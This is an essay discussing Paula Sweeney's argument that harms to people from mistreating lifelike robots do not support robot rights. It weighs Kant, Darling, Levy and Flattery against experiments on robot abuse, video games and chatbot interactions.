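# Paula Sweeney's argument that indirect harms do not support social robot rights

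## The argument that mistreating robots harms people

Some writers on technology want the law to protect certain robots from violence, much as it protects animals from cruelty. They accept that the robots feel nothing, but argue that mistreating them can harm people. Someone who beats a lifelike machine may become more callous towards human beings, set a bad example, or upset onlookers. These harms are indirect because they reach people through the treatment of a robot. In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (2022), Paula Sweeney, a philosopher at the University of Aberdeen, rejects this case for robot rights. Her two main opponents are Kate Darling, who works on law and robotics at the MIT Media Lab, and David Levy, who writes about artificial intelligence.

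The best-known demonstration of how people react to violence against robots is a workshop that Darling ran with Hannes Gassert at the Lift conference in Geneva in early 2013. *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021) recounts how about thirty participants split into five groups, each with a Pleo, a toy dinosaur that whimpers and squirms when someone lifts it by the tail. The groups named their robots and dressed them for a fashion show. After a coffee break, the organisers announced that the Pleos had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment. People protested. A few tapped their robots softly on the back, and one woman took the batteries out of hers, explaining a little sheepishly that she wanted to spare it the pain.

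Darling and Gassert then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, but nobody would use them. They offered to spare any group's robot if one of its members destroyed another group's. A woman picked up the hammer, stopped in mid-swing and bent down to pet the dinosaur. A participant took the hatchet to his own group's robot only after the organisers threatened to destroy all the Pleos, and he needed several blows to destroy it. Retellings differ on the details. Darling's short statement for Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013) describes four groups, though still one destroyed robot, named Ralf. Tobias Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, a reply to Sweeney and other critics, ends the story with everyone refusing.

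Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science" and allows that the participants may have been taking their cue from one another. It does illustrate that adults can balk at hurting a machine they know has no feelings. The workshop did not test how they would treat other people after getting used to hurting one. When Darling asked the participants afterwards whether the law should protect robots from abuse, most thought the idea ridiculous, despite their discomfort.

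### Which robots, and why not for their own sake

For Sweeney, a social robot is any robot that engages with people socially, whether or not its makers intended it to. PARO, a robotic baby seal that keeps dementia patients company and responds to them in a pet-like way, was meant to be social. The Roomba vacuum cleaner was not, but owners talk to it and grow attached to it. Other definitions are narrower. The chapter *Social Robots and Society*, for instance, defines a social robot as one designed to deal with humans in interpersonal ways, and refers to the Roomba simply as a robot.

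The choice of definition would matter to anyone drafting a law. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, suggests covering embodied, partly autonomous objects designed for social interaction. She sees a difficulty with this, because people also want to protect machines that evoke sympathy without being designed to. Her example is a six-legged military robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it.

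All parties assume for the sake of the argument that none of these machines has sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. On a common view, which Flattery adopts, moral status comes from sentience, so a PARO has none on this view. Any reason to protect it must then come from something other than the PARO itself, and Darling finds such a reason in Immanuel Kant.

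### From Kant's dog to Darling's robots

Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, which in his view are not self-conscious and exist as means to human ends. He still thought that a master should keep a faithful dog that has grown too old to work. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, he says that a man who shoots such a dog breaks no duty to the dog but damages the humanity in himself that he owes to mankind, because cruelty to animals makes a person "hard also in his dealings with men". Kant cites Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty*, which begin with a child tormenting a dog or cat and end in murder. He adds that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because they have been hardened by getting used to the sight of death, which can happen without any cruelty on their part.

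Darling extended this argument to robots in a paper written in April 2012 and published in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016. In the magazine version of 2012, she sums up Kant's point as "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons" and says that it extends logically to robotic companions. The extension relies on people responding to a robot as if it were alive even though they know it is a machine. Darling reports that owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, put it out of the room while they changed their clothes and felt guilty about returning it to its box. She argues that if people confuse alive and lifelike to that extent, there may be reason to take the same attitude to robotic companions as to pets.

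It is less clear that Kant's own text supports the extension. He bases duties to animals on an analogy. A dog's acts resemble human acts and, he says, "spring from the same principles", so gratitude to the dog is practice in gratitude to people. A Pleo's whimper resembles a dog's, but it springs from a tilt sensor. Kant treats inanimate objects separately, condemning their wanton destruction because somebody else might have a use for them. He does not mention hardening there. Darling's conclusion follows if robots are classed with dogs, but if they are classed with inanimate objects, the only duty that follows is not to waste what others could use. Kant had no occasion to decide between these classifications, and Sweeney's disagreement with Darling is largely about which to choose.

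Darling's second argument does not depend on Kant. She observes that laws on animals tend to follow affection more than biology. Americans turned against slaughtering horses for meat but not cows, and the campaign to save the whales gained support after the public heard recordings of whale song. A society attached to its robots might protect them in the same way. Sweeney answers this argument from attachment in a 2021 paper and sets it aside in the later one. Darling offers both arguments tentatively. She warns that protection would limit owners' property rights and might discourage research, and she calls the question "by no means simple".

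Levy reaches robot rights by another road. He rejects the comparison with animals, because animals suffer and robots do not. What worries him, in the 2009 article that Sweeney quotes, is example: the way people treat humanlike robots will teach those around them how to treat human beings. Children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may conclude that people can be treated likewise, even if its programmers have made sure that it feels no pain. (Levy is writing about robots that are "artificially" conscious, so his machines are not quite the ones that Sweeney has in mind.)

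### Four routes from the robot to people

These writers are concerned with several different harms, and evidence against one may not affect the others. Sweeney announces four arguments but does not number them, and her discussion could be divided in more than one way. This section uses its own division into coarsening, copying, distress and practice.

Kant worried about coarsening. A person who keeps causing pain behaviour, real or simulated, gradually loses the aversion to causing it, which Sweeney calls desensitisation. This could happen to someone who smashes robots in private.

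Copying requires someone who witnesses the mistreatment, or at least learns from it. Levy's example is the screaming parents, and Darling's is a toddler who kicks a robotic pet. The toddler's parents step in partly to save an expensive toy, but also because the child could easily equate kicking it with kicking a cat or another child. In 2021 Darling added that Google and Amazon had built optional features into their voice assistants to encourage children to ask nicely, after parents complained that the devices taught rudeness. This is good evidence that parents worry, but it doesn't show whether their worry is justified.

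Distress is the simplest of the harms because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving differently later. Soon after the Pleo went on sale in 2007, videos of people "torturing" it appeared online. Some viewers were amused, but others accused the videos' makers of horrible cruelty. Darling also imagines a child who loves a robot at home and then sees older children torment one like it on the playground.

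Sweeney adds an argument about practice, which she adapts from the dispute over shooting games. By mistreating robots, people might practice techniques for hurting others or get over their reluctance to do so. She does not attribute this argument to Darling or Levy.

A ban on hurting robots in public would prevent most of the distress and much of the copying, but not coarsening or practice at home. To prevent those, the state would have to regulate what people do in private with machines they own.

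### Flattery's version

Flattery has given the argument its most explicit form. He speaks of "sentient-like" robots, meaning robots that look and behave like sentient beings, and calls the whole the Indirect Robots Argument. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become likelier to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them likelier to treat humans badly.
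3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

"Badly" means in ways that would be wrong if the robot had moral status. Premise 2 is a moral claim, which Flattery assumes, and he takes it to state an obligation that other considerations can outweigh. Premise 1 is empirical, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. The word "regularly" excludes a single case, such as the man with a hatchet in Geneva.

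Flattery also explains why premise 1 might be true. Lifelike robots trigger people's moral reactions, such as the urge to stop or to comfort. Repeatedly suppressing those reactions weakens them, so the person reacts less strongly when a human is hurt. The Pleo workshop lends some support to the claim that robots trigger these reactions, but none to the claim that suppressing them carries over to people. Darling acknowledges that the effect is unknown. She recalls telling Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knew whether violence towards lifelike robots was a healthy outlet or, as Brooker put it when he finished her sentence, "whether it just trains people's cruelty muscles".

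The three-line argument fits coarsening best, though with small changes it would also fit copying and practice. It does not cover the distress of onlookers, who suffer whether or not anyone treats humans worse afterwards. A defender of robot rights who loses the dispute over premise 1 can therefore still argue from onlookers' distress.

### Protection for whose sake?

If the argument succeeds and a legislature forbids people to beat robots, the robots would benefit because fewer of them would be broken, but nobody would owe them anything. Similarly, the old dog in Kant's example gets its place by the fire because of what its master owes to mankind. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, whom Flattery quotes, find this unsatisfactory. On their view, a right that exists only for our sake is not a real right. Coeckelbergh thinks that the reason for giving something moral consideration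 should lie at least partly in its own well-being or status. Gunkel objects that Darling's proposal is centred on humans throughout and "instrumentalizes others".

Flattery answers that the complaint ignores the argument's starting points. The argument's defenders assume that moral status depends on sentience and that robots have none. Given those assumptions, there is no "other" to instrumentalise, and the robot has no claims to overlook. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh dispute the assumptions because both hold that moral status arises from relationships and not from inner properties. But this is an objection to the sentience-based account of moral status in general, and Flattery seems right that relying on that account is not a special defect of the indirect argument.

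Part of the complaint still holds. A protection that exists for people's sake lasts only as long as the facts about people support it. If beating robots turned out to make people gentler, Flattery's premise 1 would be false and the robots would lose their protection, even though nothing about them had changed. A right grounded in a being's own sentience does not depend on other people's psychology in that way.

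### What Sweeney claims

Sweeney argues that, on existing evidence, indirect harm gives little reason to extend moral or legal protective rights to social robots. She adds that such rights could hamper the development of robots for social care. She does not claim that violence towards robots is entirely acceptable, and her position allows for disapproval without a law. Her argument draws on her own account of a social robot as a mechanical object onto which people project a fictional character.

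Sweeney limits her claim in several ways. Her arguments address moral rights, but she takes them to bear on legal rights too because moral rights are generally the precursors of legal ones. That step is a little awkward here, since a legislature can protect people from indirect harm without first deciding that robots have any moral right. Laws against public indecency, one of her own examples, give no rights to objects. She sets sex robots aside because, she says, arguments about them often depend on attitudes to pornography and gender stereotypes. This may remove the hardest case for her. She also allows that people may in future have other reasons, which she does not consider, to refrain from violence towards robots.

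The most important restriction on Sweeney's argument is that it applies to present circumstances, in which people generally do not think that social robots feel pain, however well the robots imitate it. She notes that some philosophers would challenge that belief. John Danaher, for example, argues that a robot can have significant moral status if it performs equivalently to beings that have it. Sweeney accepts that the case for robot rights would need to be reassessed if people came to think that robots might be capable of feeling pain.

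## Is a damaged robot more like an animal or a fictional character?

Darling's extension of Kant works only if robots are relevantly like dogs. Sweeney objects that we believe pain causes a dog's yelp but "explicitly believe" that it does not cause a robot's whimper. Kant's cruel master gets used to hurting something he thinks can suffer, while a person who smashes a Pleo robot gets used to breaking a machine they believe does not suffer. If knowingly causing pain is what hardens people, smashing robots should not harden them.

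Sweeney makes a similar point about children copying adults. Nobody expects a child who sees a parent hit a crashed laptop to conclude that it is acceptable to hit people, and nobody campaigns for laptop rights. She argues that a child would draw a lesson about people only from the mistreatment of something the child already sees as like a person in at least some ways.

The laptop is an easy case, though, because it doesn't flinch or plead, and Darling and Levy worry about machines that do. A parent who hits a laptop shows a child that it's acceptable to hit things, but a parent who keeps hitting a humanoid robot while it cries also shows the child how to respond to crying. Whether children learn that second lesson is an empirical question that the laptop example doesn't answer.

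Sweeney thinks Darling's argument draws support from the domesticated-animal view, on which we should model our relationship with social robots on our relationship with pets and working animals. This is true of Darling's argument but not of Levy's. Levy rejects the animal analogy, as Sweeney notes in a footnote, and starts from the likeness between robots and people. He expects owners to feel affection and even love for humanlike robots, and to treat them like humans in other ways, so his argument would be no weaker if everyone stopped thinking of robots as pets.

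Sweeney's more general condition, that people must class robots with humans in some respect, does apply to Levy's argument. But he could say that humanlike robots meet it because they look and talk like people, which a child can notice without any theory of robots. To answer him, Sweeney needs to explain how people respond to lifelike machines and why that response is harmless. She offers fictional dualism as the explanation.

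### How a machine gets a character

Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, accepts that people's feelings for robots are real and sometimes strong. People also grow attached to wedding rings, bicycles and plants, and are sad when something happens to them, but don't empathise with them. She suggests that empathy distinguishes our reaction to social robots from our reaction to these other things. This raises the question of what people can be empathising with, since the machine has no feelings.

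Sweeney starts with novels and films, where an author or screenwriter has already created the character and the audience's imagination adds only a little. She calls this passive character engagement. A child playing with a teddy engages actively, inventing the teddy's thoughts and moods and projecting them onto it. The teddy contributes only its looks, which may guide the child somewhat. The character is an overlay, entirely distinct from the stuffed toy underneath.

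Sweeney sees a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional overlay, so a person who deals with it socially is dealing with an "embodied fictional character". Its makers supply a base for the character, sometimes without meaning to. The Roomba moves about by itself, and PARO adds a look, a feel and sounds. People imagine the rest. Someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa is imagining that it has desires and that the sofa is frustrating them. Sweeney says that dealing with such a character is a new experience for us, though puppets might seem to be a precedent. People easily confuse the object with the character, but she thinks that they can separate the two, with some effort, whenever they remind themselves what the machine is.

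Sweeney applies this to the landmine robot whose test the colonel stopped. According to the *Washington Post* report she quotes, he could not stand the pathos of watching a "burned, scarred and crippled machine" drag itself forward on its last leg. On Sweeney's account, the colonel had projected onto the robot a character that felt pain and fear, and he pitied that character. She grants that he may have felt the same kind of pity he would feel for a mine-sniffing dog with the same injury. But that does not mean he should class the robot with the dog, because two very different things can make us feel the same way.

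In a footnote, Sweeney wonders whether people fictionalise animals too, giving them motives and emotions that have little to do with their actual psychology. This is plausible, since pet owners often credit their pets with opinions about people. If so, the fictional overlay does not distinguish robots from animals, because a dog can have an overlay and also be in pain. The difference lies in what goes on inside them, a question that Sweeney agrees "continues to play an important role". Fictional dualism explains why people pity a damaged robot, but the reason for not acting on that pity is still that the robot feels nothing.

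### Tears at the cinema

Sweeney argues that if people are empathising with a fiction, their empathy should be given the same weight as other responses to fiction. Few people would want a law to stop screenwriters from hurting their characters, however much the audience cries. In the later paper, she describes a cinema audience who are devastated by a film but laugh minutes later at how hard they took it. Some characters stay with us almost as friends do, but we don't make life decisions out of empathy for them. She expects distress at seeing a damaged robot to fade in the same way, because onlookers know that the pain is feigned, whereas distress at seeing a living thing hurt lingers.

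This is plausible, but she cites no study of how long either kind of distress lasts. She says only that it is "doubtful" that research shows long-term emotional effects of watching robots come to harm.

Sweeney points out that teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot break a real object, whereas a film villain who stabs James Bond in the leg does no real damage, even to the actor. She thinks this difference explains part of the discomfort people feel about the robot, since they dislike watching someone smash windows even in a house due for demolition. She cites work by Fiery Cushman and colleagues on "action aversion", the idea that the look and mechanics of an action can repel people regardless of what they think about its outcome. This idea is awkward for her because, if it is right, people may recoil from hitting a lifelike robot without inventing any character for it, and knowing that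 nobody gets hurt may not stop them.

The comparison is also limited because a cinema audience only watches. Its tears are a guide to how distressed onlookers might be when someone hits a robot, but a poor guide to whether hitting the robot coarsens the person who does it.

### Does the reaction wait for the belief?

Flattery thinks that people's moral reactions respond mainly to behaviour that looks like a sign of sentience, and that disbelief in robot pain has little control over them. If he is right, suppressing those reactions towards a robot could weaken them even in someone who knows that the robot feels nothing.

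Some of his evidence is informal. In 2015 Boston Dynamics published a video in which an employee kicks Spot, its four-legged robot, which staggers sideways and scrambles to regain its balance. Viewers knew that Spot was a machine, yet many expressed discomfort or anger. In the same year hitchBOT, a robot with pool noodles for arms, tried to hitchhike across the United States. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, it covered about 300 miles before it turned up in Philadelphia with its head severed and its arms torn off. People mourned it on social media.

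People who post about a robot are the ones who felt something, so such episodes cannot show how common the feeling is. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, in *I saw it on YouTube*, describe most of the evidence on how people react to robot abuse as anecdotal or drawn from a few laboratory studies. Flattery concedes that his examples are not controlled experiments, but he also cites several formal studies. In one, people watched videos of someone treating a robot harshly and felt more empathy when the robot was humanlike.

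Flattery also relies on a study by Darling and colleagues with Hexbug Nanos, small robot bugs. According to the summary in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), participants were more hesitant to hit the bug with a hammer if they had first read a story about its preferences and experiences. Flattery takes this as support for his view because people hesitated to hit something they did not think was sentient. The result supports Sweeney's view at least as well, because the story made the difference, and it gave participants a fictional character to associate with the bug.

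Evidence of this kind is compatible with fictional dualism, which aims to explain such reactions, but it weakens the objection from belief. Knowing that a robot's pain is feigned evidently doesn't stop people from reacting to it, so we cannot assume that this knowledge keeps the reaction from fading. Belief may still determine what people approve of. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel note that how much mind people perceive in a robot influences how they think it may be treated. A person can therefore wince when someone kicks Spot and still judge the kick acceptable.

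Flattery considers another reply, inspired by Robert Sparrow's work on sex robots. Perhaps hurting robots makes people likelier to hurt sentient beings only if the first act represents the second to them. Flattery answers with a dilemma. If people do not represent a sentient being when they deal with a robot, they have moral reactions anyway, so representation is unnecessary. If they represent one automatically, they cannot avoid the risk by choosing to think of the robot as a machine. The first half does not show that representation is unnecessary, since a reaction can occur without it and still not affect how anyone treats people. The second half is a problem for Sweeney. On her theory, people who hurt a robot are imagining a character in pain, so the theory gives her no reason to deny that the act represents hurting a sentient being.

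Flattery comments directly on fictional dualism only in a footnote. He calls it interesting and adds that its central claims are empirical, though Sweeney does not discuss this. She describes her argument as philosophical and supports it with analogies. But whether people invent a character for a Roomba, and whether they can set the character aside at will, are empirical questions.

Sweeney might reply that fictional dualism is partly a proposal. She writes that we should "conceive of" robots in this way, and that it is arguably up to us how to categorise them as they enter society. A proposal doesn't have to describe how people think now, but for that reason it cannot rule out harm to people who have not adopted it.

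### When pity makes people act

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer propose a related view, the depiction theory, on which people take a social robot as a depiction of a social agent. If they are right, people should feel towards robots roughly what they feel towards characters in films and novels. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023), a commentary on their article, points out that some reactions to robots do not fit this prediction because, like ordinary emotions, they move people to act. The commentary still defends the depiction theory and suggests two ways to explain the mismatch.

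The same difficulty arises in Sweeney's own example, where the colonel acted on his feelings by calling off the test, even though this set back a useful project somewhat. One possible answer is that film audiences can't intervene, whereas people near a robot can. Children often act on behalf of their teddies, tucking them in or going back to fetch them, so the teddy half of Sweeney's hybrid can explain the colonel's action. But her reassurance depends on the film half, where feelings pass without consequences.

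### Shocking a robot and shaking one

Two sets of experiments looked at what people do when someone asks them to hurt a robot. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram had told participants to give a student an electric shock for every mistake, at a higher voltage each time. The student was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in increasing pain and eventually begged to stop.

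In the new version, 20 students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven sat facing a robot that could show emotions on its face and shake its arms. The experimenter said the robot's learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to teach it 20 word combinations and raise the voltage by 15 volts after every shock. As the voltage rose, the robot moved more intensely and its speaker played lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and "Please, please stop". When participants wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

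In Bartneck and colleagues' robot version of Milgram's experiment, all 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's original, 40% did, and the mean final shock was 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. This favours Sweeney, because participants treated the robot differently from a person even though it pleaded much as Milgram's actor had. But the comparison is rough, because Milgram ran his study four decades earlier and the two groups therefore differed in more than the kind of victim.

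The result is also less damaging to Flattery's argument than it looks. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but the experimenter's urging always overrode it, which is the kind of suppression Flattery worries about. The experiment ended with the last shock, so it could not show whether participants were less reluctant to hurt a person afterwards.

Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, studied how people react when a robot seems to be in pain. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, published shortly before she defended her doctoral thesis in November 2024, describes several of her tests. In some, she and her colleagues asked participants to shake a robot violently. The robot either did nothing or made pitiful sounds and gave other responses that people associate with pain. Participants were less willing to shake it again after it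 responded as if in pain. In another test, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task.

Here the robot's behaviour changed what people did, as Flattery would predict, and they accepted some tedium to spare it. Cinema audiences don't have to make that choice about a character. The university's account gives no sample sizes or percentages, so the strength of the effect is unclear. Another possible explanation is that the participants found the robot's pitiful noises unpleasant and accepted the tedium to avoid hearing them.

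Published experiments by Wieringa and colleagues raise a doubt about whether people believe that robots feel no pain. In two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, people read about a robot called George. In the first, George's caretaker either re-oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Across the two experiments, participants who read that he harmed George rated it as more capable of feeling pain than those who read that he looked after it. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the text described George as able to detect and simulate emotions. So people's disbelief in robot pain may be weakest while somebody is hurting the robot. But these participants only read about George, as they would about a character in a short story, and they may have been rating the character. Sweeney could count that as an example of a fictional overlay.

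### How much the model settles

Sweeney has made two different claims about fictional dualism. In 2021 she concluded that once we accept it in place of the domesticated-animal view, "the case for significant indirect harm is lost". A year later she wrote that it "does not in itself determine an answer" to whether robots should have rights in order to protect the morality of society. It might show only that our relationship with domesticated animals is the wrong guide.

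The two papers address different harms, so this is less of a retreat than it looks. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Sweeney sets aside the argument that hurting robots damages society's morals, saying that we must first understand our emotional reaction. That left mainly the distress of onlookers, where the comparison with film fits best. The 2021 conclusion is therefore broader than the argument behind it, and the 2022 statement better describes what the model can do. Coarsening and copying depend on how people's treatment of lifelike machines changes them over time. Calling the robot's suffering fictional doesn't settle that, because the same question arises about violent fiction, so Sweeney turns to the evidence on video games.

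## Does violence towards robots lead to violence towards people?

Before she discusses games, Sweeney considers the comparison with cruelty to animals. Kant thought that such cruelty hardens people, and Darling offers some modern support for him by noting that many American states have abuse-reporting laws that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney doesn't dispute the link but replies, citing Hume, that correlation is not causation. Something else about certain people, such as a general tendency to aggression, may lead them to hurt both animals and human beings.

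### Animal cruelty and a shared trait

A shared trait can produce a strong correlation by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 inhabitants are aggressive. Of these, 50% hurt animals and 40% hurt people, and neither kind of cruelty affects the other. Of the other 900, 2% hurt animals and 2% hurt people, again independently.

| | Hurt animals | Of these, also hurt people | Don't hurt animals | Of these, hurt people |
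|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (100) | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Others (900) | 18 | about 0.4 | 882 | about 18 |
| Whole town | 68 | about 20 (30%) | 932 | about 38 (4%) |

In this town, people who hurt animals are about seven times as likely to hurt people as those who don't, but hurting animals has never made anyone more violent towards people. If all animal abuse stopped tomorrow, just as many inhabitants would go on hurting people. Reporting laws would still make sense, because a social worker who finds a beaten dog has reason to check on the children, whatever explains the link. The link is a reason to watch people who abuse animals, but it doesn't show that protecting dogs would make children safer.

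There is a similar correlation for robots. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) compared 40 Twitter users who had tweeted at one of two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia, half of them abusively. The researchers collected 50 other tweets by each user from around the same time and found that users who had abused the robots tended to be more abusive in their other tweets too. This could be because a shared trait causes both kinds of abuse or because abusing robots coarsens people, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

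Flattery accepts that research on animal cruelty has not settled which way the causation runs. He thinks an underlying trait, such as a lack of empathy, probably explains some cases but doubts that it explains all of them. He also argues that continued abuse is likely to entrench such a trait in people who already have it. Suppose that in the invented town hurting animals raised an aggressive person's chance of hurting people from 40% to 50%. The rate among animal abusers would then be about 37% instead of 30%, and nobody who saw only that figure could tell how much of it was due to the cruelty.

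Sweeney is therefore right that the correlation doesn't establish Kant's claim, but it doesn't count against the claim either. Entrenchment is plausible, though Flattery offers no study that isolates it. To isolate it, researchers would have to compare equally aggressive people who do and don't hurt animals, preferably over several years.

### Violent video games

Unlike animal cruelty, violent video games resemble robot abuse in that the players know nobody is in pain. In *Mortal Kombat*, one of Sweeney's examples, a player can pull out an opponent's internal organs. The character acts as if in agony, but the player explicitly believes that it feels nothing. Sweeney asks why violence towards robots should make people more violent if violence in games doesn't.

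Sweeney relies on Karen Sternheimer's 2007 article on whether video games kill, which covers the school shootings in the United States in the late 1990s. Almost 200 press articles linked the shootings to first-person shooter games. Many of the killers had been alienated at school and diagnosed with depression, but few articles mentioned this, and those that did gave it little weight. Sweeney concludes that the causal claims about games and shootings are "hopelessly weak". This seems right, since so few of the many people who play these games have carried out shootings.

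Sweeney is less careful with evidence that games are good for players. She cites a 2002 overview by Kevin Durkin and Bonnie Barber, which found that adolescents who play computer games, including the most violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, like school more and have good mental health. She infers that there is more evidence that games aid healthy development than that they cause violence. But these are correlations too. Teenagers from close and comfortable families may be more likely to have games at home. By the standard Sweeney applies to animal cruelty, the finding shows only that playing games is compatible with growing up well, not that it helps.

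Flattery replies, in part, that it is unsurprising that nobody has shown that violent games cause serious violence, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in which people played them for months and then had the means and opportunity to assault somebody. Researchers can study milder outcomes. Flattery cites a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution that linked violent games to more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and to less empathy and helpful behaviour. He also cites a 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson that found no such link, and he calls the research inconclusive.

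On this evidence, a link between games and serious violence is unproven, and a link with milder aggression is contested. The evidence is too weak to support a confident claim that games make people dangerous, but it doesn't justify Sweeney in treating the worry about games as groundless. This is particularly so because Flattery's premise concerns only treating humans "badly", which includes behaviour much less serious than assault.

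Flattery also doubts that games are the right comparison, since a robot has a body and shares the room with the person who hits it. Flattery therefore thinks that research on animal cruelty is more relevant. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* similarly says that people react strongly to physical movement, and that in one study they treated even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive. Embodiment may well make each act of violence more affecting. But the indirect argument is about what people do regularly, and few people can afford to destroy more than one or two robots, whereas a keen gamer kills thousands of characters.

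### Letting off steam

Sweeney also suggests that hurting robots might do some good. In violent games and in sport, nobody is harmed without consenting to it, and the violence stays within a restricted setting. She thinks this may let people release pressure safely, and that damaging a robot could also work as "anti-violence training" or as an outlet for aggression. Other people might just find it funny. She notes that children playing a skateboarding game will fling the skateboarder at a wall for the slapstick.

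She presents this as a possibility and cites no test of it. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), the Princeton researchers Guingrich and Graziano call the same idea "relief" and contrast it with "practice", in which doing something to a machine makes a person more likely to do it to people. They discuss a 2020 proposal by Luria and colleagues for "cathartic objects". One is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and vibrates harder with each added tool until they all fall out. Luria also imagines people throwing knives at a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain.

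Guingrich and Graziano reply that, according to research on catharsis, venting anger doesn't by itself reduce later aggression and can increase it. This is a serious problem for the idea of a safe outlet. It matters less for Sweeney's point about slapstick, since people who are amused aren't venting anger. The research they cite is also about anger in general, so applying it to robots requires a further inference.

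Their evidence about machines comes largely from children's use of voice assistants. Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks and found that the aggressive tone children used for loud commands often carried over into their conversations with family and friends. One parent said of a son who shouted, "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." This suggests that a habit can spread, but the habit isn't clearly cruelty, since a child who shouts at a voice assistant may only be trying to be heard.

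### The self-defence robot

Sweeney considers a more literal kind of practice, in which people use robots to learn how to hurt others. Critics of shooting games say the games train killers. Marcus Schulzke replies that using a controller is too unlike using a gun for the skill to transfer. He compares this to *Guitar Hero*, in which players press buttons on a guitar-shaped controller in time to a song. He says an expert at the game would find a real guitar no easier to learn than someone new to the game would.

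Sweeney admits that this reply works less well for robots, because kicking a robot is very similar to kicking a person. She imagines a robot built to teach self-defence, weighted so that it responds to a blow roughly as a human body would. She thinks a student who moved from the robot to a human partner would find the experience entirely different. The robot has no soft flesh, sweat, blood or warmth, and fighting it would feel more like fighting a standard lamp than a person.

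The example is odd for her purpose, since nobody would buy the robot if its students learned nothing they could use on a person. She could have argued instead that the transfer of technique is not much of a threat. Self-defence classes already use human partners to teach people how to hurt others, and few of us want to ban these classes.

Sweeney accepts that engineers may one day make robots physically indistinguishable from humans, so in the end she relies on the claim that hurting a person feels very different from hurting something you believe cannot feel pain. Someone who enjoys destroying a robot, she writes, is "no more emotionally prepared to harm a living thing than anyone else is".

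Sweeney's appeal to how different the two acts feel assumes what the desensitisation argument denies. Defenders of that argument can agree that hurting a person is much harder than hurting a robot. They claim that repeated violence towards lifelike robots makes hurting a person easier than it was, and the difference in feeling doesn't refute that. A medical student may find cutting into a patient quite unlike cutting into a cadaver, and still find it easier because of the practice. Sweeney adds that there is no evidence that robots prepare anyone emotionally for real violence. If she is right, that is a good reply, but it doesn't depend on how the acts feel.

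The emotional gap may also be narrower for social robots than for a lamp. Wieringa's participants were reluctant to shake a robot that made pitiful sounds, and Wieringa told Popular Science that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that simulates distress.

### Experiments on spillover

A direct test would randomly assign some people to mistreat a robot and others to treat it kindly or leave it alone, then measure how each group treated a person. Flattery writes that he knows of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly.

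The experiment closest to this design used a chatbot. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited 200 Americans with supervisory jobs and had them work with ChatGPT on a public statement for a toy company and then on an ethical dilemma. They randomly assigned participants to praise the chatbot, to blame it and say it should be ashamed, to express anger at it, or to stay neutral. Each participant then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a testing step before a product's release. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, they hid an instruction in white text. Excluding the people it caught left 151 emails.

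Participants who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21. They also expressed more disappointment. This is evidence that how people treat a machine can affect how they address a person a few minutes later. But the differences the paper reports are between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone, so praise may have made people gentler without blame making anyone harsher. The two tasks were also similar, since both involved responding to poor work. Telling a chatbot to be ashamed is unkind, but it is much milder than beating a robot that whimpers.

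Other experiments test only contact with a machine. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) gave participants two and a half minutes to write a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption ("Im bearly full!") supposedly written by another participant, Taylor. In both studies, which recruited 500 and 761 people, those who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings.

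The differences were between 0.21 and 0.24 standard deviations. At 0.24, a randomly chosen person who had worked with the "AI" would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Tey and colleagues also found that people were more demanding towards the supposed AI, though not significantly less polite. Nobody was cruel to it, and giving a weak joke a low mark is hardly mistreatment. But the result does show that a brief exchange with a machine can affect how people judge a stranger.

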